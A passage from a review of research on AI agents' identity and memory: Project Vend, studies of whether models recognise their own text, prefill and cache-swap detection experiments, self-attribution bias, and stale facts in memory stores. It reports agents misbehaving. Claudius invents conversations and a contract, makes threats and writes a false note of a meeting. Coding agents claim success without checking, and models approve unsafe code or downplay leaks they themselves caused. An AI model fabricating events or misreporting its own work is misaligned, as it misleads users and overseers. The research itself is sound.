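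Whether an agent survives a change of model depends on what the individual is, and philosophers disagree about that. If it is one model's run through a conversation, as Beckmann and Butlin's argument suggests, a new model means a new individual, even halfway through a chat. Chalmers prefers to identify it with the whole thread, in which each model takes over the conversation from the last, so the individual can survive the change. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies psychological continuity to agents and requires a core of characteristics that changes slowly, if at all. An upgrade could change that core too quickly to meet this condition, even if every file stayed the same.

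Users will judge for themselves whether an agent is the same. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) argues that their judgment depends on whether they still find the cues by which they used to recognise the agent, as well as on whether the account and chat history survive. If the new model stops teasing Grace about her Friday meetings, she may feel that someone else has taken over, even though the company's records would show no break.

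### Behaviour that departs from the file

An agent can also act out of character even when its model hasn't changed. A later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026), traces one cause to the harness. Many harnesses retrieve each part of an agent's identity only when it seems relevant. The agent's name might be in the prompt at one step, its role at the next and its duty of privacy at a third. The agent could correctly answer a question about each one, yet never have all three in the prompt when it decides what to do.

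The paper defines two scores over short stretches of an agent's activity. Weak persistence is the share of stretches in which every part of the identity is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step, so it can never be higher than weak persistence. If one rule is active only on even steps and another only on odd steps, weak persistence is 100% and strong persistence is zero, and the agent will fail any task that needs both rules at once. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't report the size of this gap in real agents.

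Loading the whole identity file at every step would close this gap, but the model may still ignore what it reads. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), a company paper about its own product, describes coding agents that retrieve a user's instruction to check their work and then declare success without checking. The product compares each request with examples of good and bad habits and adds a warning to the prompt when it detects a risk. In a test on six models, the warnings made the agents less likely to fabricate things but had no significant effect on the other three behaviours measured.

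Sometimes an agent's memory software breaks a rule in its identity file without the model's involvement. Perrier and Bennett give the example of an agent that assures a user it never stores personal data while its memory software is saving the full transcript to disk. The statement matches the identity file, and the model can't see what is on the disk.

### Notes of events that never happened

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its prompt. Its system prompt described it as "a digital agent" for which people from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, could do physical work.

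On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier, and overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

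Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Anthropic says no such meeting took place. Claudius gave employees the April Fool's explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

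The system prompt described Claudius correctly, but that didn't prevent any of this. The false note may even have helped by giving Claudius a reason to behave like a digital agent again. This is awkward for the view that an agent is whatever its files describe, because the meeting it described would then be as much a part of Claudius's history as any real delivery. An operator could check such a note against the shop's message logs, but Claudius, reading it a week later, would have had no memory of its own to contradict it.

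## Whether models recognise text they wrote themselves

Suppose the scheduling agent opens its memory store and finds an unsigned note: "Grace agreed to move the interviews to Thursday." The agent may have written it last week after talking to Grace. But the complaints agent could have saved it in the wrong folder, Nadia could have typed it, or an outsider could have planted it. Without a label, the agent would have to tell from the text whether the note is its own.

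Researchers call a model's ability to recognise its own writing self-recognition. An agent with this ability could also notice when a text's authorship label was wrong. Findings differ on whether models have it, partly because studies test for it in different ways.

### Four tests and what guessing would score

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two texts | Pick the one it wrote | 50% |
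| Judging one text | Answer yes or no to "Did you write this?" | 50% if half the texts are its own |
| Naming the writer | Pick the right model from a list | 10% with ten models |
| Detecting inserted words | Say whether somebody else put words into its side of a conversation | 50% balanced accuracy |

Yes-or-no tests can mislead when the two answers aren't equally common. If a model wrote only one text in ten, it can score 90% by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging two rates:

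$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{own texts accepted}}{\text{all own texts}}+\frac{\text{other texts rejected}}{\text{all other texts}}\right)$$

A model that always gives the same answer gets 50%, whatever the mix of texts.

A model can recognise its own writing more easily when choosing between two texts than when judging one, because it can compare them. An agent that finds an unsigned note in its memory store usually has no second text to compare it with.

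### From early signs to a clear failure

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that several models had some ability to tell their own summaries from those of people and other models. The better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own summaries when it graded them. That year, Tim Davidson and colleagues found no general ability among models to recognise their own answers. When models had to pick their own answer out of several, they tended to pick the one they thought best, whoever had written it. This habit can look like recognition, since a strong model's own answer is often the best one.

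In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts one at a time and answered whether it had written each one. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, but the models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM identified nearly half of them as its own, regardless of which model had written them.

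The models did no better when asked which of the ten models had written a text. They were right about 10–11% of the time, which is close to chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning suggests that they associated good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet. That mistake came from out-of-date knowledge and doesn't show whether the model could recognise its own style.

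By contrast, Desai and colleagues found that the best newer models can name the company behind nearly all stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of these texts without a list to choose from. For eight other companies, the models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, perhaps because some companies train their models on a rival's output.

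The best models no longer show the failure that Bai and colleagues found, at least on texts of this kind. But Opus 5.5 must have been nearly as good at recognising text from competitors' models as text from Anthropic's, so its success looks like general knowledge of styles rather than special knowledge of itself. Recognising a model's style also wouldn't show which of two agents on the same model wrote the note about Thursday, and one line gives far less evidence of style than a story.

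### Information the model fails to use

Models may have more information about who wrote a text than their answers show. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three small models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracy was 39%, 49% and 49%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' hidden states, the numbers they compute while reading, differed clearly between their own texts and other people's. Zhou and colleagues argue that most of this difference disappears when a model turns its final state into a "yes" or a "no".

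To recover it, they first collected the final states that a model produced for its own texts and for texts from another source, and found the main directions in which each group varied. They assigned each new text to the group whose directions fitted its state better, and edited the state to push the model towards the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

The method improves the answers by adding a classifier trained on labelled examples, and the edit makes the model repeat the classifier's answer. So the experiment shows that the information is there, but not that the model could use it without help. Results also depended on who wrote the other texts. With the method, Qwen could tell its own texts from human ones 99.5% of the time, but from Llama's only 66%.

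### Recognising a character

A larger model did well without any editing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B one-sentence summaries of news articles, outside the conversations that had produced them, and asked whether it had written each one. The model put the probability at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for summaries by people and famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare. In a separate set of 20 human summaries, the probability averaged 0.16.

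This is impressive for a single sentence, but the model wasn't exactly recognising itself. It was similarly confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version that existed before developers trained it to act as an assistant. G. also had the model write summaries as different characters. The model gave a 0.89 probability that it had written the librarian's summaries and only 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. G. therefore describes the ability as recognising the Assistant, the default character that training gives a model.

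To see how this might work, G. measured the model's uncertainty as it read each summary. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$ coming next. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token and higher when many tokens seem possible. For a summary written as character $p$, G. calculated

$$\Delta H_p=H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p)-H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

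Across 22 characters, the more uncertain the model was when reading the summary as the Assistant, compared with reading it as the character who wrote it, the less often the Assistant claimed the summary as its own (a correlation of −0.81).

The same comparison did not predict the model's answers when it judged summaries while playing a distinctive character. A better predictor was how much easier the text was for that character than for the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant with 22 other characters in this comparison, but none worked as well for the distinctive judges. Two characters could also differ sharply in how they judged each other's summaries. As a pirate, the model gave the dragon's summaries a 0.97 probability of being its own, but as a dragon it gave the pirate's only 0.30.

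These are correlations within one model, so they don't show how the model reaches its answer. Low entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the model predicts famous passages very easily but still classifies them as text it didn't write.

The results suggest a problem for agents whose identity files give them a strong voice. If the file fails to load, as happened to Paul, the model would be acting as the Assistant when it judged its old notes, and it might not recognise the ones it had written in character. Two agents with similar voices might also mistake each other's notes for their own. G. didn't test either case.

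### More certain when reading its own text

A model can also react to its own writing without being asked about it. In the companion study *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read their own and one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, which G. and Lindsey call implicit recognition.

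The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed OLMo 3 through its training. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other text. After training on example conversations, it was more certain about its own text, but only when that text appeared on the assistant's side of a chat. Later stages extended the effect to text on the user's side and text outside any chat. This matters for memory because a harness often puts stored notes outside the assistant's turns.

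When a model reads its own text, its entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) stays low, partly because the text contains few surprises for it. As a model reads, it keeps an internal measure of how unlikely each token was according to its own predictions. When G. and Lindsey artificially increased that measure, the model became less certain about what would come next. A model's entropy can stay low without the model knowing why the text is easy to predict or being able to report that it wrote the text.

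### Words placed in the model's mouth

Developers can often "prefill" a model's answer by writing the start of it, and the model continues as if it had written those words. Detecting a prefill is a form of self-recognition within one conversation, and it gives the best clues about how models recognise their own text.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for harmless questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games. They then planted text arguing for the other answer and asked the model whether someone had inserted anything. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and had no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 55–68%. More explicit prompting raised its detection rate to 95% for planted reasoning.

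When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue conversations in which turns had been replaced, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement, and they did so rarely. An agent could therefore recognise that it didn't write a passage in its log and still carry on as if it had.

The models also relied on clues that had little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues showed them records of coding sessions, some from their own work and some from other models. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify a session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 said that nearly none of the sessions were its own, and was wrong about most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers considerably. An agent reading its own old logs could make similar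 mistakes, particularly if a software update had changed the log format.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model also uses what it had been about to say to judge whether a word was its own. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, and the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's internal states from before the answer, the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it.

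Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the answer. The model seems to check a planted word against its own earlier states, at least sometimes. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

### Replacing the stored states

G. and Lindsey tested the same idea in Llama-3.1-70B by changing its cache, which holds the model's internal results for the earlier tokens of a conversation. The experiment replaced some of these results but left the visible text alone:

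1. The researchers gave the model an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting".
2. They began its answer with "Haggis is", words the model had itself produced when asked to describe haggis.
3. The model finished the answer and then reported whether someone had written the beginning. In the five subject areas they used, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had.
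4. In a separate run, they gave it the specific request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", and saved the internal results for that request.
5. They returned to the first conversation and replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the specific one.
6. The probability that the model reported a planted beginning fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

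The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model apparently makes the comparison when it needs to report who wrote the words, rather than as it reads them.

The researchers could also cause false alarms. They let the model choose a food and write its own answer, then swapped in the stored results for the haggis request. When they timed the swap suitably, the model wrongly reported a planted beginning in all eight areas they tried.

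The planted words came from the same model, so their style probably didn't reveal that they were planted. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic while reading the request and later compares the answer with that topic. But the replacement states also contain the request for haggis, so the model may have matched the answer to that request without consulting any intention. Lindsey's experiment is better evidence on this point, because the model could still copy out the original sentence correctly at suitable injection strengths.

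A model's explicit report of whether it wrote a text depends on something other than the surprise measure. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap in the directions representing entropy and surprise, the model's verdict didn't change. The rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. The two abilities use different mechanisms, so a model can predict its own text easily and still fail to identify it as its own.

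### What remains in a later session

These experiments each covered a single conversation, and none of them tested recognition across sessions, but they suggest why an agent would find it harder to recognise its own notes in a later conversation. The model's internal states from when it wrote a note are gone once the session ends. If the harness sends the complete old transcript to the same model, the model can compute much the same states again. But a memory store usually adds only a line or two to a new prompt, and the model can't reconstruct from that what it was about to say when it wrote the note.

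The remaining clues to who wrote a note are its style, content and label. Style is a poor guide when a separate model extracts facts from the chat, because the wording may come from that model rather than the one that talked to Grace. Content doesn't help much either, since anyone in the office could have written that the interviews were moving to Thursday. So for most short notes, the agent would have to rely on the label.

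No published study appears to have tested directly whether an agent recognises notes from its own earlier sessions. The tests by Bai and colleagues and by G. come closest, because the models saw each text outside the conversation that produced it. But those tests were about whether a text came from a particular model or character, and many agents can share the same model and character. G. and Lindsey also acknowledge that they didn't test models on prompts that mix their own text with retrieved documents and files, which is what an agent with a memory store normally reads.

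Researchers could test this directly by mixing an agent's notes with notes by a person, a different model and a second agent on the same model, then asking the agent in a later session which notes are its own. The second agent's notes would be the most important comparison, because if the first agent claimed them as often as its own, it would only be recognising the model they share.

### Training recognition, and damaging it

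Changing how well a model recognises its own text may affect other behaviour. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that became harmful in many situations after further training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice. In nearly every case, this training also made the models worse at picking their own summary from a pair, so that they were right only about 50% of the time.

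The researchers then trained models on 2,000 pairs of summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and rewarded them for choosing their own. When models had this training before the harmful training, they usually behaved better afterwards. On GPT-4.1, it was the only preparation that reduced all four measures of harmful behaviour, though a different preparation sometimes worked better in other models. When the same exercise treated random answers as correct, the models' later behaviour was more harmful.

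When recognition training came after the harmful training, it helped GPT-4.1 about as much as training on correct medical advice or general knowledge did. Recognition training is therefore not especially good at reversing the harm, though it may protect a model's usual character if it comes first. Tagade and colleagues don't claim that it gives models real self-knowledge. For builders of agents, the more practical concern is that further training can remove a model's ability to recognise its own text, although the losses here followed training on deliberately harmful examples and ordinary training may not cause them.

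### Going easier on its own work

An agent that recognises a note as its own might trust it too much. Panickssery and his co-authors found a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference, which suggested that recognising a text leads a model to favour it. But a model may also prefer its own text because the text is good, or because familiar wording is easy for it to process.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed wording from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then rate their own and one another's selections. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by guessing. Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the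 strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the models' overall preference for their own selections was close to zero. Models may still favour their own prose, which gives them more to recognise than a list of story elements does.

Models scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The effect was nearly the same whether the label was true or false. Most models raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's, but GPT-5.5 did only the latter.

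Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that where work appears in the conversation has a much stronger effect on how models judge it. They asked models to judge code and other actions, either in a new prompt or straight after the model had produced them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it was in their own previous turn. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new prompt, but 0 when it had just leaked them.

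The models also became worse at telling good work from bad. In a new prompt, a model rated working code above faulty code 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. In the coding tests, the effect mostly disappeared when the code in the previous turn came from another model. Khullar and colleagues take this to suggest that the models recognise their own answers in some way.

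Simply telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues also found that a label has a small effect, as their 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of their scale. When they repeated their test on research proposals, the labels raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

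If the harness restores an old conversation and asks an agent with a memory store to check its earlier conclusions, the agent may judge them leniently. It is probably safer to put the conclusions in a new prompt, next to the evidence for them, and leave out who wrote them until the agent has judged whether they are true.

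## How remembered facts go out of date, and where to catch them

A note can be true when the agent saves it and false by the time the agent reads it. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) gives the example of a user who is writing to a colleague, Alex Chen, and has typed "the standup with Alex is at". The two used to meet at 9:30 and have since agreed on 10:45. A stale record is one that used to be true and that the assistant's memory still returns as current. Here, that would be a record giving 9:30 as the time of the standup.

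Developers disagree about when to deal with the old time. Some want the memory software to retire it as soon as the new one arrives, so that later prompts contain only 10:45. Others would keep both messages, with their dates, and let the model work out when it answers which one applies.

The case for retiring the old time early is that even if the time changes only once, the agent may need it a hundred times. Each prompt that contains both times is another chance to pick the wrong one. Retiring the old time early also keeps prompts short and helps weak models as well as strong ones.

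The case for waiting is that the software would otherwise have to decide whether a fact is out of date before anyone knows the question. If it wrongly treats a new message as replacing an old one, it hides a correct fact, and even an excellent model can't use a fact that isn't in its prompt. Whether a fact is out of date can also depend on the question. Someone who has just broken a leg doesn't need cycling routes this week, but still owns a bike and may want to insure it.

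### Supersession and slot keys

Software usually retires a record by supersession, which means marking the old value inactive when a new value for the same thing arrives. To detect that two messages are about the same thing, the software gives each record a slot key, a label such as "Alex Chen, standup time", and compares the keys.

Each record $f$ has a time $a_f$ when it becomes active and a time $b_f$ when it stops. The store treats it as current at time $\tau$ if

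$$a_f\le\tau<b_f$$

A new record has no end, so $b_f=\infty$. When another record $f'$ with the same key and a different value arrives at time $u$, the software sets $b_f=u$, $a_{f'}=u$ and $b_{f'}=\infty$.

Suppose that on 3 March, Alex and the user agree to hold the standup at 9:30. The first record is active from that day, with no end date. On 17 March they move the standup to 10:45, so the software closes the first record and opens a second that day. A search on 20 March finds only 10:45, but 9:30 remains in the history in case someone asks when the standup used to be.

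Deng and Sinchaisri prove that this rule leaves at most one active value per key. If a value is active before an update, the update ends its interval at the moment the new value's interval begins. Because an interval excludes its end, only the new value is active afterwards. Updates must happen one at a time, and a search must never see a half-finished update.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the active value is true. The interval records when the store treated the fact as current, which may differ from when it was correct. If Alex writes on Tuesday that the standup will move next Monday, the simple rule retires the 9:30 time immediately, and the assistant is wrong for the rest of the week. Superseding a fact also leaves the old value in the history, so when a user asks the agent to forget something, the software must also erase the history.

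### Stale values with and without keys

Deng and Sinchaisri tested the rule on synthetic messages about 160 changeable facts, such as meeting times, rooms and deadlines. Each fact changed zero to four times, and the message history also included 1,000 irrelevant messages. They made five versions of this history and wrote 1,200 unfinished messages like the one to Alex. Before any model wrote a reply, they examined the records that the memory software added to the prompt, at most six for each request. They counted a prompt as clean if it contained the current value, no outdated value and no value belonging to someone else with the same name.

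Two stores received identical records, but one ignored the keys. Without keys, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one. With keys, none of the 1,200 prompts did, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%. Keys raised the share of clean prompts from 24.7% to 87.7%, and nearly all the remaining errors involved people with the same name.

The 70.3% figure is probably much higher than most people would see, because four-fifths of the facts in the test changed at least once. Deng and Sinchaisri recalculated the results for a store in which 70% of facts never change. In that case, the store without keys gave clean prompts 60.3% of the time, and the store with keys stayed at 87.7%.

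Better search methods did not remove the need for keys. BM25 returned an outdated value for 80.2% of requests even when given the participants' identities, and favouring recent records reduced this only to 78.4%. An embedding search did no better, since a message giving the old time resembles the request as closely as a message giving the new one. With the search limited to active records, BM25 did about as well as the paper's own ranking method.

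The prompt can be out of date even when the memory store is correct. To save time, a harness may prepare search results in advance and reuse them. When those results were one relevant update behind, every request about a changed fact received the old value.

### Two ways to get the key wrong

The keys in that comparison were nearly always right. Deng and Sinchaisri then introduced two kinds of error. In a missed merge, the software doesn't give the new standup time the same key as the old one, so both stay active. In a false merge, it files the new time under the wrong key, such as "Alex Chen, meeting room". The software then retires a room number that was still correct, and the old time, 9:30, may stay active because nothing replaced it.

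These are the percentages of requests affected:

| Errors introduced | Clean prompt | Outdated value in prompt | Current value no longer active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% missed merges | 79.7 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 20% missed merges | 57.9 | 37.0 | 0 |
| 40% missed merges | 37.6 | 59.2 | 0 |
| 5% false merges | 79.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| 20% false merges | 55.3 | 19.3 | 22.5 |

When the two errors occur at the same rate, they spoil about the same number of prompts, but a missed merge is easier to recover from. The prompt usually contains both times, so the model may choose the right one. After a false merge, a correct room number is missing, and nothing in the prompt suggests that it is.

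The models' replies support this. With each type of error at a 5% rate, 18.3% of prompts contained an outdated value, but the small model Qwen2 7B repeated one in only 4.2% of its replies. In another test, some messages arrived late, so an old value could replace a newer one. The prompt then often contained only the outdated value, which appeared in 13.3% of prompts and the same share of replies. Sorting updates by the time stated in each message fixed the problem, provided the stated times were correct.

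A key can also be too broad. If Alex has both a daily standup and a weekly sync, and the software files both under "Alex Chen, meeting time", saving a new time for one marks the other meeting's time as outdated. In a test of such cases, the current value reached the prompt for only half the requests. Including the type of meeting in the key solved this. A key that is too narrow might instead create two slots for one meeting, such as "standup" and "morning check-in".

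### Why finding more revisions gave worse prompts

A language model seems well suited to assigning keys because it can recognise a revision in unfamiliar wording. Deng and Sinchaisri compared four small models with a simple rule that assigned a key only when a sentence contained a known name, a known noun such as "standup" and a suitable value. They had Qwen2 7B paraphrase the messages to make the task harder. They used 1,012 of the 1,268 paraphrases and kept the original wording where a paraphrase had changed a name or value.

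| Key assigner | Recall of keys | Messages without a key | Messages in the wrong slot | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 80.7% | 245 | 0 | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4% | 7 | 88 | 59.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 99.1% | 11 | 93 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 5 | 13 | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.0% | 25 | 38 | 59.3% |
| No keys | – | – | – | 24.3% |

The models found nearly every key, but their prompts were worse than the rule's. The rule's only mistake was leaving some messages without a key, whereas the models sometimes chose the wrong slot for the right person. For three of the four models, the most common error of this kind was filing a room as a meeting time. Deng and Sinchaisri conclude that choosing the right slot matters more here than catching every revision.

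That is plausible, but the counts don't fully explain the size of the gap. Qwen2.5 7B misfiled only 13 messages, about 1%, but the current value was no longer active for 27.5% of its requests, compared with 4.7% for the rule. In the earlier test, deliberately misfiling 5% of revisions removed the current value for only 6.1% of requests. Something else in the stores the models built probably contributed to the losses.

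All four models still did far better than using no keys. Letting a model decide on updates directly was less reliable. In a smaller test modelled on Mem0, each model saw a new record and the five active records most similar to it, then chose what to do with the new one. Between 29% and 60% of prompts were clean, depending on the model.

### Finding keys in ordinary conversation

Every key assigner in that test worked with a fixed set of slots, but users don't provide one. Deng and Sinchaisri then ran a harder test using LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations between users and a chat assistant. They used 32 of its questions about facts that change during the conversations, where the old and new answers both appeared word for word.

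Qwen2 7B was asked to create a key for each relevant message and to reuse its wording when the same property came up again. It gave keys to 1,198 of 2,369 messages, using 1,025 different keys. The old and new answers did not get the same key for any of the 32 questions. For instance, a model might label one message "user, running time" and a later one "user, personal best", and the software would treat them as separate facts.

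Adding similar existing keys to the prompt helped the model match the old and new answers for 2 of the 32 questions, a merge recall of 0.062. It also made the model reuse keys across unrelated questions in 29.4% of cases, up from 4.2%. No other method matched more than two pairs. Between 59% and 72% of the prompts contained an outdated answer, depending on the method.

This is the most serious problem for retiring facts early, because new facts almost never superseded old ones. Memory systems also struggled with decisions that changed during GroupMemBench's group chats. However, the LongMemEval test is small and used only 7-billion-parameter models. Deng and Sinchaisri acknowledge that a system trained to choose consistent keys might do better.

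The test also did not show that waiting works. BM25 with a preference for recent messages needs no keys, and it produced clean prompts for 25% of the questions, the same share as the best method with keys.

### When the model sees both versions

If the store keeps both the older and newer versions of a fact, the model has to choose between them. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this using part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark for agents with memory. The models get a numbered list of 455 statements, in which a higher number means a newer statement. If an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the test counts Kyd as the right answer.

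BM25 found the newest statement for all 100 questions, so the prompt always contained the right fact. Qwen2.5 7B still answered only 45% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained about four statements, and 32% when it contained about 34.

The researchers then isolated the effect of the old fact in 74 questions. When the prompt contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5 7B and the larger Qwen3 14B both answered every question correctly. When the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3's to 87.8%. All 50 errors repeated the old value, although the instructions explained that higher numbers replaced lower ones.

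Part of this effect may come from the models' training, because many of the old statements were true in the real world and the new ones were invented. Training gives a model no such reason to prefer 9:30 for Alex's standup. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, which didn't have this bias, Qwen2 7B repeated an outdated value in 45 of the 154 cases (29%) where the prompt contained one. That is lower than Qwen2.5's 55% of errors, though the tests differ in other ways.

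Instructions didn't help much in that test either. Telling Qwen2 7B to use the most recent dated record raised its share of correct replies from 62.9% to 65.4%. Limiting the search to active records raised it to 84.2%.

Deng and Sinchaisri also had Qwen2 7B remove outdated records from the search results before the reply. This cut the share of prompts with an outdated value from 80.0% to 38.1%, but the model also removed so many current values that only 45.4% of prompts still had one. The extra step added about two-thirds of a second to each request, while the search itself took less than a thousandth of a second.

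These results count against waiting, but the models were small and some are already old. Outdated facts affected Qwen3 much less than Qwen2.5, and a leading model might ignore nearly all of them. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests of 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared, including the difficulty of finding facts in the middle of a long text, and another 34% had weakened significantly. Someone should repeat the experiments on outdated facts with current models before treating them as a lasting argument for retiring facts early.

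### When memory does worse than none

An agent that remembers outdated facts can do worse than one that remembers nothing. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition for this. Let $\xi$ be the probability that an outdated value reaches the prompt, $\eta$ the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from whatever in memory is still correct. Memory does net harm if

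$$\xi\eta>b$$

Outdated memories can make an agent perform worse than having no memory at all. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and at one stage the tool that worked changed without warning. During that stage, an agent with no memory succeeded 30.9% of the time, while one that remembered every past success succeeded only 21.0% of the time. The results were nearly the same when the agent ran real tools on real files. The agent followed a fixed program, so the test isolates the effect of memory but doesn't show how often a language model would follow outdated memories.

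The researchers' system, TEPA, succeeded 95.0% of the time. It tracks how often the evidence has supported each record ($s$) and conflicted with it ($f$), and estimates the record's reliability as

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires a record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, a record with 20 successes would be retired only after 49 failures. TEPA therefore also retires a record when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which it can check after three outcomes. Most of its remaining errors came just after the change, before enough failures had accumulated. TEPA can reactivate a retired record if new evidence supports it.

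A simpler system that let each new success replace the last one did no better than keeping everything. But a failed tool stayed in memory until the agent happened to find one that worked, so this isn't a fair test of replacing facts that people state outright. On MemoryAgentBench, which states each new fact directly, the simpler system and TEPA both scored 89.0%. Keeping everything scored 58.3%, even with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the answers. Some of that difference may come from old facts taking up space in the search results.

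In a test of changing user preferences, an agent that kept every record succeeded 13.8% of the time after the preferences reversed, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. A version of TEPA that tried out new records before trusting them reached 87.2%, but over the whole test it did no better than the agent without memory. Retiring old preferences prevented the harm from outdated records, but memory had little room to improve results in this test.

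TEPA also depends on good keys. Retiring facts doesn't help an agent combine the remaining ones, and TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required several facts in sequence.

### Changes that nobody announces

People often mention a change without saying that it makes an earlier statement out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and distinguishes two kinds. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same thing. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Matching slot keys would miss the second kind, because the injury and the commute have different keys.

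The STALE benchmark places 400 such scenarios in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Language models wrote them, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Some of the expected conclusions are still debatable. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives there, but they could be travelling.

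Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?").
- A question with a false assumption treats the old fact as true, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan on the grounds that the user cycles daily.
- A practical request depends on the change without mentioning it ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

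The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. The first four received the chat history itself, although the researchers removed some irrelevant sessions for GPT-4o mini. The last three used memory software with GPT-4o mini.

| System | Average | Asked (direct conflict) | Asked (propagated) | False assumption (direct conflict) | False assumption (propagated) | Practical request (direct conflict) | Practical request (propagated) |
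|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
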